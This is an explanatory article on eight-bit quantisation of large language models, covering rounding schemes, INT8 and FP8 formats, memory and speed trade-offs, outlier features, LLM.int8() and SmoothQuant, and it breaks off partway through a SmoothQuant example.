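# Eight-bit quantisation of large language models and its effect on model behaviour

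## What does it mean to store a language model in eight bits?

Eight-bit quantisation stores a large language model in about half the usual memory. A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Developers normally store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list of permitted values, which has at most 256 entries in the eight-bit case. The quantised copy then needs one byte per weight, plus a small amount of extra data. Nearly every weight changes slightly, so the copy is not quite the same model as the original.

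How much the weights change depends on the rounding method, the number format, and which parts of the model the software rounds. The label "8-bit" doesn't specify any of these, so two 8-bit builds (a build is one quantised copy, made with a given method, format and software) can differ from the original in different ways.

### Weights, activations and matrix products

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a row of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Some recent designs use a stream several vectors wide, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one. Every number that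 the model computes along the way, including those in the residual stream, is an activation. The model computes new activations for every token but uses the same weights for every prompt.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Most of the computation in both is matrix multiplication. To get one output number, the model multiplies each incoming activation by its own weight and adds up the products. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it does this 4,096 times per token, using about 16.8 million weights. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper that made eight-bit inference practical for very large models, reports that these matrices hold 95% of the parameters and account for 65–85% of the computation in models of 6.7 billion parameters and up. Eight-bit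 methods therefore quantise the matrices and mostly leave the rest of the model unchanged.

An ordinary weight is a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit stores the sign, some store the exponent (the order of magnitude) and the rest store the mantissa (the digits). FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16 has 8 and 7, so it covers the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number but with less precision. Neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart in BF16 and 0.05% to 0.1% apart in FP16, but FP16 overflows above 65,504.

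Calling FP16 or BF16 "full precision" is a reasonable convention, though older papers reserve the phrase for 32 bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) takes it as established that training in either format matches the results of 32-bit training. Most developers also publish and benchmark their models in 16 bits, so the 16-bit file is a natural reference point for a quantised copy, even though it too contains some rounding.

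### Absmax and zero-point rounding

The commonest way to get from 16 bits to eight is absmax rounding, short for absolute maximum. The software finds the largest absolute value in a set of numbers, divides every number by it, multiplies by 127 and rounds to the nearest integer. The results all lie between −127 and 127 and fit in one byte each. It then stores one extra number, the scale, which is the largest absolute value divided by 127. Multiplying a stored integer by the scale gives back an approximation of the original:

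$$q_i = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_i = s\,q_i, \qquad s = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{127}$$

Take the four numbers 0.423, −1.27, 0.057 and 0.896. The largest absolute value is 1.27, so the scale is 0.01.

| Original | Divided by 1.27, times 127 | Stored integer | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.423 | 42.3 | 42 | 0.42 | −0.003 |
| −1.27 | −127 | −127 | −1.27 | 0 |
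| 0.057 | 5.7 | 6 | 0.06 | +0.003 |
| 0.896 | 89.6 | 90 | 0.90 | +0.004 |

Each error is at most half a step, which here is 0.005. An error of a given size is a larger fraction of a small number than of a large one. The error on 0.057 is about 5% of its value, while the error on 0.896 is less than half a percent.

Absmax leaves some integers unused when the range of the numbers is not symmetric around zero. Some layers, for example, produce only activations of zero or more, so the integers from −127 to −1 go unused. Zero-point rounding spreads the integers over the actual range, from the smallest number to the largest, and stores a second constant, the zero point, which is the integer that stands for zero. For the same four numbers, the range is 0.896 − (−1.27) = 2.166, and zero lands on the integer 22. Dividing the range into 254 steps gives a scale of about 0.0085 instead of 0.01, so the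 steps are about 15% smaller while each number still takes eight bits.

Multiplying two zero-point numbers takes more arithmetic than multiplying two absmax numbers, because each carries an offset and the product expands into four terms instead of one. Dettmers and colleagues note that this can be slow on chips without a special instruction for it, and that practitioners rarely use zero-point rounding for reasons like this. Weights also tend to lie fairly evenly around zero, so the method offers little benefit for them.

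### How many numbers share a scale

The largest value in the set determines the scale. Adding a fifth number, 12.7, to the four above raises the scale from 0.01 to 0.1, which makes the grid ten times coarser for the other four. The value 0.057 then comes back as 0.1, and 0.423 as 0.4.

The remedy is to let fewer numbers share a scale. The coarsest option is one scale for an entire tensor (a matrix or other block of numbers), which may cover tens of millions of weights. A finer option gives each row or column its own scale, and the finest of the three divides each row into groups of, say, 64 or 128 weights, each with its own scale. The extra scales take little storage. A 16-bit scale adds 0.004 bits per weight when 4,096 weights share it, and 0.25 bits per weight when 64 do.

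What small groups do cost is speed, for a reason that goes back to how a matrix product works. Suppose that all the activations of one token share the scale $s_x$, and all the weights feeding output $j$ share the scale $s_j$. Then

$$\sum_i x_i w_{ij} \approx s_x s_j \sum_i q_i r_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ and $r_{ij}$ are the stored integers. The chip can multiply and add plain integers, keeping the total in 32 bits, and apply both scales once at the end. Dettmers and colleagues call this arrangement vector-wise quantisation. If the scale changes every 128 weights along the sum, the trick no longer works for the sum as a whole: the chip has to stop after each group and rescale the partial total before it goes on.

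### Evenly spaced integers or small floats

Absmax as described produces INT8, eight-bit integers on an evenly spaced grid. FP8 uses the same eight bits for a floating-point number. Micikevicius and colleagues at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel published the usual specification in 2022. It has two variants: E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 5 and 2. They recommend E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, the correction signals that a model needs only during training.

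E4M3 has eight evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The step between values is 0.125 from 1 to 2, and 32 from 256 up to the maximum of 448. The smallest value above zero is about 0.002. The designers reached 448 by using the codes normally reserved for infinity, and nearly all of those for "not a number", to represent ordinary numbers. Under the standard rules the maximum would have been 240. E5M2 has only four values per doubling but reaches 57,344. FP8's step grows with the size of the number, unlike INT8's fixed step, so its rounding error stays roughly proportional to the number.

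FP8 needs a scale too. Mapping the largest of the four example numbers to 448 gives a scale of about 0.0028:

| Original | Stored in E4M3 | Recovered | Error in E4M3 | Error in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.423 | 144 | 0.408 | −0.015 | −0.003 |
| −1.27 | −448 | −1.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.057 | 20 | 0.0567 | −0.0003 | +0.003 |
| 0.896 | 320 | 0.907 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

E4M3 recovers the smallest number ten times more closely than INT8 does, and makes a clearly worse job of 0.423 and 0.896.

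Researchers have disagreed about which format is better. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded trained 16-bit models to both formats. On a question-answering test, the language model BERT Base scored 88.19 in 16 bits, 88.09 in E4M3 and 76.89 in INT8. For a model of the GPT-3 design with 6.7 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better) went from 8.51 in 16 bits to 8.41 in E4M3 and 10.29 in INT8. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding FP8 worse than INT8 on most well-behaved layers and better only where a layer has significant outliers. It also estimates that FP8 circuits are 50% to 180% less efficient than INT8 circuits.

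These findings conflict less than they seem to. Micikevicius and colleagues used a single scale for each activation tensor in their comparison, and with that arrangement a few very large activations, called outlier features, reduce the accuracy of an evenly spaced grid most. Which format is more exact depends on how the numbers are distributed.

### How large the rounding error is

If 4,096 weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero and share one absmax scale, the largest in magnitude is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero. Dividing by 127 gives a step of 0.03 standard deviations. Rounding errors are spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, so their root-mean-square size is the step divided by √12, or 0.0086 standard deviations. By this rough estimate, the typical error is just under 1% of the typical weight.

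With four bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7. Software usually compensates by using smaller groups of weights, such as 64 per scale. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest of 64 lies about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the step is 0.37 standard deviations and the typical error is about 10% of the typical weight. NF4, a four-bit format that spaces its sixteen values to suit a bell curve, gives a slightly smaller error.

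For floating-point formats the calculation runs a little differently, because the step follows the number, but it rests on the same bell curve:

| Format | Weights per scale | Typical error, as a share of the typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | no scale | 0.2% |
| INT8 | 64 | 0.6% |
| INT8 | 4,096 | 0.9% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | hardly matters | 2.7% |
| Four-bit integers | 64 | about 10% |

Shrinking the INT8 groups from 4,096 values to 64 reduces the error surprisingly little, much less than going from four bits to eight. On weights with a bell-shaped distribution, E4M3 has about three times the error of INT8. E4M3 is more accurate only when the largest value in a group is more than about 12 standard deviations from the mean, because such an outlier widens the INT8 step but barely affects E4M3. This probably explains most of the disagreement over which format is better.

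Real weights may not follow a bell curve, and heavier tails would raise the INT8 error figures. When the model adds up thousands of products, the rounding errors partly cancel. But if the weights behave like random numbers, the products partly cancel too, so the matrix's output has about the same relative error as its weights. Rounding the activations to the same accuracy would raise that error from 0.9% to roughly 1.2%. These figures are not enough to predict whether the model will write a different sentence. That depends on how the errors travel through dozens of layers and on how close the choice of each next token was before quantisation, which only experiments can settle.

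### Rounding the weights alone, or the activations too

Weight-only quantisation, written W8A16, stores the weights in eight bits and keeps the activations in 16. Just before each multiplication, the software converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers, so the chip does the same arithmetic as it would for the unquantised model. The method uses less memory and moves less data between memory and chip. The rounding happens once, when someone creates the quantised model, so every prompt is processed with the same slightly altered weights.

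Weight-and-activation quantisation, or W8A8, rounds both weights and activations so that the chip can multiply eight-bit numbers directly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), FP8 can theoretically double computing speed compared with BF16. The software cannot round activations in advance, because they do not exist until the model receives a prompt. It either calculates their scales as it runs or sets them beforehand using sample text, which is called calibration. The rounding error therefore varies with the input, and an unusual prompt can produce activations that the calibration text did not.

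Even a W8A8 build usually uses eight-bit numbers only for the inputs to each matrix product. The product comes out in higher precision, and the residual stream can stay in 16 bits. Micikevicius and colleagues converted BF16 numbers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model to E4M3 without a separate scale for each tensor. Several settings matched the original perplexity of 10.19 when they rounded only the inputs to the matrix products, but no single setting was good enough when they also rounded the residual connections, and the standard one gave 12.59. They conclude that such cases need a scale per tensor.

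### Rounding a finished model, or training in low precision

Most eight-bit builds come from post-training quantisation, which rounds a finished 16-bit model without further training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a recent example, the FP8 version of Evon-RL-Gen. Like many current models, Evon-RL-Gen is a mixture of experts, in which the feed-forward parts are divided into many separate blocks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Its developers froze the BF16 model and converted the experts' weights and activations to E4M3. They kept the attention matrices, the routers, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the output head (the last matrix, which scores possible next tokens) in BF16. About 94% of the parameters are in FP8. So "an FP8 model" commonly means one that stores most of its parameters in FP8 and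 keeps the parts more sensitive to rounding in a more precise format.

A developer can instead use low precision during training itself. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V3, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) claims that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the method. The system keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. At each step it rounds them to E4M3, with one scale for every block of 128 by 128 weights, and rounds the activations with one scale for every 128 numbers of a token's vector. It uses these eight-bit numbers for the matrix products in the forward and backward passes, then applies the corrections to the 32-bit copy. Corrections too small to show up in eight bits can therefore build up over many steps. The embeddings, output head, routers, normalisation and attention operators stay in BF16 or 32-bit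 precision.

One obstacle came from the hardware rather than the format. The NVIDIA H800 chips that DeepSeek used add up FP8 products with only about 14 bits of precision. In a test on random matrices, with sums of 4,096 products, this alone caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers avoided the problem by moving the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. Each group's scale can be applied at the same step, so using small groups added almost no extra computation.

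DeepSeek tested the recipe on two smaller models, of about 16 and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a BF16 run. This is good evidence that FP8 training works, but it concerns average loss, not how the finished models behave. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) is more cautious. It takes DeepSeek's need for custom machinery as a sign that earlier FP8 schemes were not stable enough to be worthwhile, and calls for rigorous checks that FP8 training is equivalent to BF16 training.

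### Models with no 16-bit original

A model trained in FP8 can still be published in BF16, by converting the 32-bit master copy of its weights. But DeepSeek wrote in the model card for DeepSeek-V3 that "we only provide FP8 weights", and pointed anyone who wanted BF16 to a conversion script. The script, *fp8_cast_bf16.py*, multiplies each stored FP8 number by the scale of its block. The resulting file is twice as large as the FP8 file. It is also a slightly less exact copy of the master weights, because the product rarely fits into BF16's seven mantissa bits and has to be rounded again, by up to 0.4%.

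For a model like this, it makes much less sense to ask what eight-bit rounding did to the original, because the 16-bit version is a copy of the eight-bit one. Training also used weights already rounded to FP8, so the model learned to work with the rounding.

Official eight-bit files have since become common. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 comparison, lists FP8 checkpoints (published weight files) from Qwen, IBM's Granite line, NVIDIA and others. Many have "FP8" in their names, which suggests but doesn't prove that a 16-bit version exists. The comparison also lists MiniMax-M2 and GLM-5.3-Flash in FP8, though their names lack the suffix. FP8 checkpoints also vary in their mix of formats. According to *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), the official FP8 checkpoint of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, stores the experts that the router chooses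 among and one very large lookup table in FP8, and everything else in BF16.

DeepSeek has since moved to four bits for most of its weights. *DeepSeek-V4* describes quantisation-aware training, which uses rounded weights late in training so that the model adapts to them. The system rounds the experts' 32-bit master weights to a four-bit float, FP4, and then expands them to FP8 for the multiplication. The expansion loses nothing as long as the separate scales of the small four-bit groups do not differ too widely within a block, because E4M3 has two more exponent bits than FP4 and can absorb those scales. DeepSeek checked that the weights meet this condition. The attention and other linear layers use FP8, according to the *deepseek v4* documentation page for vLLM, which many people use to run such models. NVIDIA also lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, as having its experts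 in FP4 and its other parameters in FP8.

DeepSeek's download page for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is tagged "8-bit precision" and "fp8". But the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in a 148.7 GiB file, or about 4.5 bits per parameter.

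## How much memory do eight-bit weights save?

Dividing a file's size by its parameter count gives the bits per weight, as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash above. The same sum run the other way predicts how much memory a model's weights need:

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 70 GB at exactly 8 bits. Real eight-bit files are a little larger because they also contain scales. One common format, from mlx-lm, a package for Apple computers, stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights, which adds half a bit per weight. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) lists this format at 8.50 bits per weight. Q8_0, the eight-bit format of llama.cpp, comes to 8.51. At 8.5 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 74.4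 GB.

The formula matches the reported size of Llama-3.1-405B. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) gives 812 GB for the model in BF16, which is two bytes for each of its 406 billion parameters. At 8.5 bits per weight, it would need about 431 GB.

Graphics cards come with a few fixed amounts of memory, so a saving matters most when it lets a model fit on a card with less memory. The table shows how much memory remains on a card after loading the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. The A6000 and RTX 6000 Ada have 48 GB, the larger A100 and the H100 have 80 GB, and the H200 has about 141 GB.

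| Bits per weight | Weights | One 48 GB card | One 80 GB card | Two 48 GB cards | One H200 | Two 80 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | too large | too large | too large | 1 GB left | 20 GB left |
| 8.5 | 74.4 GB | too large | 5.6 GB left | 21.6 GB left | 66.6 GB left | 85.6 GB left |
| 8 | 70 GB | too large | 10 GB left | 26 GB left | 71 GB left | 90 GB left |
| 4.5 | 39.4 GB | 8.6 GB left | 40.6 GB left | 56.6 GB left | 101.6 GB left | 120.6 GB left |

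The 16-bit model only just fits on an H200. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B in BF16 on a single one. Manufacturers usually count card memory in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than a billion bytes, so there is somewhat more room than the table shows, though the software uses some of the extra.

Small models can also exceed the memory of cheaper cards. Llama-3.1-8B needs 16 GB at 16 bits. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on storing one model at several precisions, leaves the FP16 version out of a speed comparison because it did not fit on a 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti. At 8.5 bits per weight, the model would take 8.5 GB.

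### Why the saving is less than half

Group scales alone lower the saving from a factor of 2 to 16/8.5, or 1.88. Dettmers and colleagues report a larger saving, 1.96, for BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Their method, LLM.int8(), uses one scale for a whole row or column, so the scales take up almost no memory. The saving is still below 2 because some parts of the model stay in 16 bits.

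A factor of 1.96 means an average of 8.16 bits per weight, so about 2% of the weights are still in 16 bits. BLOOM's embedding table is almost exactly that size, with 250,880 rows of 14,336 numbers, or 3.6 billion parameters (2.0% of the model). LLM.int8() also handles the outlier features in 16 bits, but that adds only about 0.1% to the memory.

Eight-bit weights save proportionally less memory in smaller models if the embedding table and output head stay in 16 bits, because the vocabulary doesn't shrink along with the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the table and the head each have 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers and together hold 13% of the parameters. Leaving both in 16 bits reduces the saving to a factor of 1.77. In Llama-3.1-70B they hold 3% of the parameters, and the factor is 1.94.

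The Q8_K_XL files used in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) store the most critical layers with extra bits, so the size of such a file is a better guide to memory use than the "8" in its name.

### The key-value cache and the activations

The formula covers only the weights. While a model generates text, it also keeps in memory two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token, in every layer and for each of several attention heads. Without this key-value cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Quantising the weights does not shrink the cache.

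Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. With 16-bit values, one token therefore takes

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.33\ \text{MB}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. At 131,072 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, the cache reaches about 43 GB. The 16-bit model then needs 183 GB in total and the 8.5-bit model 117 GB, so the saving falls from 47% to 36%.

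On a single 80 GB card, the 5.6 GB left beside the 8.5-bit weights would hold the cache for about 17,000 tokens, shared among all the conversations running at the same time. Many programs can also store the cache in eight bits, which halves its size. That is a separate setting with its own rounding error, and a model described as "8-bit" might not use it.

Activations also take up memory while the model processes tokens, and researchers who study them often want to save them. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers per token, so saving it after every layer in 16 bits takes 1.3 MB per token, four times as much as the cache. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of how models represent true and false statements, estimates that storing the activations for all its models and datasets would take about 1 TB of disk.

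### Mixture-of-experts models

The router in a mixture-of-experts model may pick any expert for the next token, so all the experts have to be in memory. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, but at eight bits it still needs roughly 671 GB of memory.

The smaller number does affect speed, since the chip reads only the experts that the router picks. This advantage shrinks when the model processes many tokens together, because different tokens use different experts. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* describes how llama.cpp can run these models on graphics cards with little memory by keeping the experts in the computer's main memory and only the attention and other always-active layers on the card. Main memory is much slower, but each token needs only a few experts from it.

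### When eight bits make a model faster

An ordinary model has to read nearly all its weights to generate one token for one user, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight, so the chip spends most of the time waiting for data. Hardware that reads 2 TB per second needs 70 milliseconds to read 140 GB and 37 milliseconds to read the eight-bit model's 74.4 GB, so the eight-bit model could be almost twice as fast.

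*Llama-Mobile* (2026), a paper on compressing vision-language models, reports a chip's speed for one token and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The chip did 195 billion multiply-and-add steps per second in BF16 and 406 billion in INT8. Each step uses one weight, which takes two bytes in BF16 and one in INT8, so both speeds correspond to about 400 GB of weights per second. The smaller weights let the chip do about twice as many steps with the same flow of data.

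When 128 tokens pass through the matrix together, as when a model reads a prompt, the chip can use each weight 128 times after fetching it, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. INT8 was still about twice as fast as 16-bit (7,278 billion steps per second against 3,471 billion), this time because the chip can do more eight-bit multiplications than 16-bit ones. The paper's own format, which is far more compressed, was faster than INT8 on one token (694 billion steps per second) but slower on 128 (6,068 billion), because using fewer bytes helps only when fetching weights is the bottleneck.

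A weight-only (W8A16) build speeds up generation for one user or a few. It does little for long prompts or a busy server, because it still multiplies in 16 bits and also has to convert the weights. A weight-and-activation (W8A8) build can speed up all three.

Eight-bit weights speed up a whole model less than they speed up its matrices, because some of the work takes the same time at any precision. *Any-Rate*'s timings for the individual 16-bit matrices of Llama-3.1-8B on the RTX 5070 Ti add up to about 17 milliseconds per token over all 32 layers, and everything else takes about 4 milliseconds. If eight-bit weights halved the 17 milliseconds exactly, the time per token would fall from 21 to 12.5 milliseconds, making the model 1.7 times as fast.

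The speed of an eight-bit model also depends on the software that runs it. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of small mixture-of-experts models with its own program for running them. On a laptop with a 15-watt processor, an eight-bit build generated about 28 tokens per second at first. With the weights still taking up the same number of bytes, it generated about 52 after the developers turned on the processor's vector instructions and added a routine that multiplies eight-bit integers directly.

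### Why LLM.int8() slowed smaller models

Rounding the activations and rescaling the results takes time, and LLM.int8() also has to pick out the outlier features and multiply them separately. Dettmers and colleagues timed these steps on one feed-forward matrix from GPT-3 models of different sizes. Converted into times, with the 16-bit multiplication as 1, their results are:

| Model size | INT8 multiplication alone | With rounding and rescaling | Full LLM.int8() |
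|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.61 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 13 billion | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 175 billion | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the two smaller models, the extra steps take more time than the INT8 multiplication saves, but in the largest they take much less. Doubling the length of a model's vectors roughly quadruples the work of multiplying by a matrix but only doubles the work of rounding the activations. Small matrices also leave much of the chip idle. In the smallest GPT-3 model, whose vectors have 768 numbers, INT8 multiplication was no faster than 16-bit multiplication even without the extra steps.

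According to the paper's main text, quantisation slows models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, though in this test the 6.7-billion-parameter model was also 16% slower. Dettmers and colleagues didn't consider this a serious drawback, since models of that size fit on most graphics cards without quantisation.

With LLM.int8(), the whole of BLOOM-176B ran on three 80 GB A100 cards instead of the eight used for BF16, at nearly the same speed. Generating one token took 247 milliseconds with LLM.int8() and 239 milliseconds in BF16. These timings date from 2022, and Dettmers and colleagues expected better-optimised code for the outlier step to improve their matrix timings significantly.

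### What this means for researchers with few cards

For someone with one or two cards, the memory saving often determines which models they can study. Dettmers and colleagues listed the largest model that various machines could run. For a server with eight 24 GB RTX 3090 cards, it was OPT-66B in 16 bits and BLOOM-176B in eight, which used about 180 of the server's 192 GB. For a desktop with four of the same cards, it was OPT-30B in 16 bits and OPT-66B in eight.

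This limit affects interpretability researchers more than most, because they usually have to run a model themselves to get its activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to separate true statements from false ones. The researchers had three A6000 cards with a total of 144 GB of memory. Llama-3.1-70B has 70.6 billion parameters, so its 16-bit weights would have filled 141 GB. The paper reports using an eight-bit float format to fit models of this size onto the cards while collecting activations. Most of the other models needed only one card.

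*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) gives limited memory as the reason for running LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B in INT8. The 7B and 13B models ran in their native precision, so when the study compares the four sizes, the two larger models differ from the smaller ones in precision as well as size.

Researchers with much better hardware also use eight bits. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about activations in plain words. The largest, based on Llama-3.3-70B, was trained and evaluated in eight bits on four H200 cards. The paper doesn't explain the choice, but the reason was probably memory. The training method puts a full copy of the model on every card, and a 16-bit copy would have left almost no room on an H200 for training.

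Other studies go directly from 16-bit to four-bit weights. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how models treat their own earlier answers, ran models of up to 32 billion parameters in BF16 on one or two 48 GB cards, but ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in four-bit NF4. At 8.5 bits per weight, those two models would have taken 75 and 77 GB, so either would have fit on two of the cards with about 20 GB to spare.

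## Why did simple eight-bit rounding fail on large models, and what fixed it?

Absmax rounding takes its scale from the largest number in a set, so a single very large number can ruin the rest. Add 63.5 to the vector 0.423, −1.27, 0.057, 0.896. The scale rises from 0.01 to 63.5/127 = 0.5, and every recovered number is now a multiple of 0.5:

| Original | Recovered without 63.5 | Stored integer with 63.5 | Recovered with 63.5 | Error |
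|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.423 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.077 |
| −1.27 | −1.27 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.230 |
| 0.057 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.057 |
| 0.896 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.0 | +0.104 |
| 63.5 | | 127 | 63.5 | 0 |

The smallest number disappears, and the other three are wrong by 12% to 18%. Only the outlier comes back exactly.

Large language models produce activations like this. In a 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues examined, the most common outlier had a median value of −58, while most other dimensions stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. If a value of 60 sets the scale, the ordinary activations can only use the fifteen integers from −7 to 7, which four bits could represent.

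### Larger models, worse results

Dettmers and colleagues took models of five sizes, all trained with Meta's fairseq software, and rounded their weights and activations to INT8 without further training. They then measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, and compared the results with a 32-bit baseline rather than a 16-bit one.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
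| No quantisation (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per tensor | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zero-point, vector-wise | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() with absmax | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With plain absmax, the 13B model predicted text worse than the unquantised 1.3B model. Vector-wise quantisation, which uses a separate scale for each token's activations and each output's weights, recovered less than half of the performance lost to rounding. Only LLM.int8() brought the 13B model back to its unquantised perplexity of 12.45.

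The smallest model, with 125M parameters, also did very badly with one scale per tensor, so the problem was not limited to large models. Vector-wise zero-point rounding almost eliminated the problem at that size but still left a gap of one point at 13B.

Test scores can fall much further than these perplexities suggest. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports the average accuracy of Meta's open model OPT-66B on four tests. The model scored 69.5% in FP16, 33.1% in INT8 with a single scale for each activation tensor, and 32.9% in INT8 with a scale for each token. Guessing would score about 31%, because three of the tests are multiple-choice and the fourth asks for a missing word.

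### Outlier features

The large values occur in the same few dimensions for most tokens and in most layers. Dettmers and colleagues call such a dimension an outlier feature if it has values of magnitude 6.0 or more in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. They chose 6.0 because perplexity stopped getting worse once they treated values that large separately. They set the other two thresholds so that the smallest model would have only one outlier feature.

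None of the models examined, which had up to 13 billion parameters, had outlier values in more than seven dimensions. In a 6.7B model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across the layers, all in six dimensions.

Setting these outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000% and cut the average share of attention that went to the most-attended token from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised perplexity by about 0.1%. A quantisation method therefore has to keep the outliers accurate, rather than clip or discard them, without sacrificing the accuracy of the other values.

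A separate scale for each token doesn't help much, because nearly every token has a large value in the same dimensions, which makes its scale too coarse for its other numbers. Zero-point rounding does better than absmax because most outlier features have values that are always negative or always positive, so absmax leaves almost half of its integers unused.

A separate scale for each dimension would solve the problem. When Xiao and colleagues simulated this on OPT-66B, accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 69.5% for the unquantised model. But the scale would change with each term of the sum in a matrix product, so the chip couldn't apply it once at the end, as it does with scales for tokens and outputs.

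### How LLM.int8() works

LLM.int8() avoids this difficulty by splitting each matrix product into two parts. For every matrix it quantises, the software does the following:

1. It looks through the incoming activations and marks every dimension in which at least one value has a magnitude above 6.0.
2. It takes the marked dimensions, together with the weights that multiply them, and computes their products in 16 bits.
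3. It rounds the remaining activations to INT8 with one scale per token, and uses INT8 weights with one scale per output. It multiplies these integers and keeps the totals in 32 bits.
4. It multiplies the totals by the two scales, converts them to 16 bits and adds the result of step 2.

In the example vector, 63.5 goes to the 16-bit part. The other four numbers return to their old scale of 0.01, and their errors shrink to at most 0.004.

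LLM.int8() rounds activations as well as weights, since more than 99.9% of the values still go through the INT8 multiplication. It is better described as W8A8 with a 16-bit exception for outliers. People often use it just to load a model in less memory, and it is easy to mistake for a weight-only method. According to Dettmers and colleagues, GLM-130B, a large open model released around the same time, did use weight-only quantisation, storing its weights in eight bits and doing all its multiplication in 16 bits.

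The manual for bitsandbytes, the library in which Dettmers and colleagues released the method, describes the same procedure as the paper. The library extracts outliers from the inputs and weights, multiplies them in 16 bits and multiplies all other values in eight. Hugging Face's *bitsandbytes* page, which covers using the library through the Transformers package, gives the same account and recommends a threshold of 6. It adds that small or fine-tuned models may need a lower one. In the library's own layer module, however, the threshold defaults to 0.0, so anyone who builds layers with it directly should set the value themselves.

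Because the software picks the outlier dimensions while the model runs, the rounding depends on the input. By the paper's definition, one large value moves a dimension into the 16-bit part for every token in the same matrix. So in principle, the software could round the values for a prompt slightly differently when it processes other prompts alongside it.

### How SmoothQuant moves the difficulty into the weights

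The splitting takes time, and Xiao and colleagues wanted a method that would run entirely on fast INT8 multiplication. SmoothQuant relies on the fact that dividing an activation $x_i$ by some number $s_i$ and multiplying the matching weights $w_{ij}$ by the same number leaves their product unchanged:

$$\sum_i x_i w_{ij} = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i}{s_i}\right)\left(s_i w_{ij}\right)$$

A large $s_i$ for an outlier dimension makes its activations smaller and its weights larger. The software can multiply the weights in advance. It can usually build the division into the previous layer too, so the division adds no work when the model runs. That layer is often a normalisation step that already multiplies each dimension by a learned number.

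The method sets each factor from the largest activation and the largest weight in the dimension:

$$s_i = \frac{\max|X_i|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_i|^{1-\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5, this is the square root of one maximum divided by the other. Suppose a matrix has one outlier dimension and one ordinary one:

| | Outlier dimension | Ordinary dimension |
|---|---|---|
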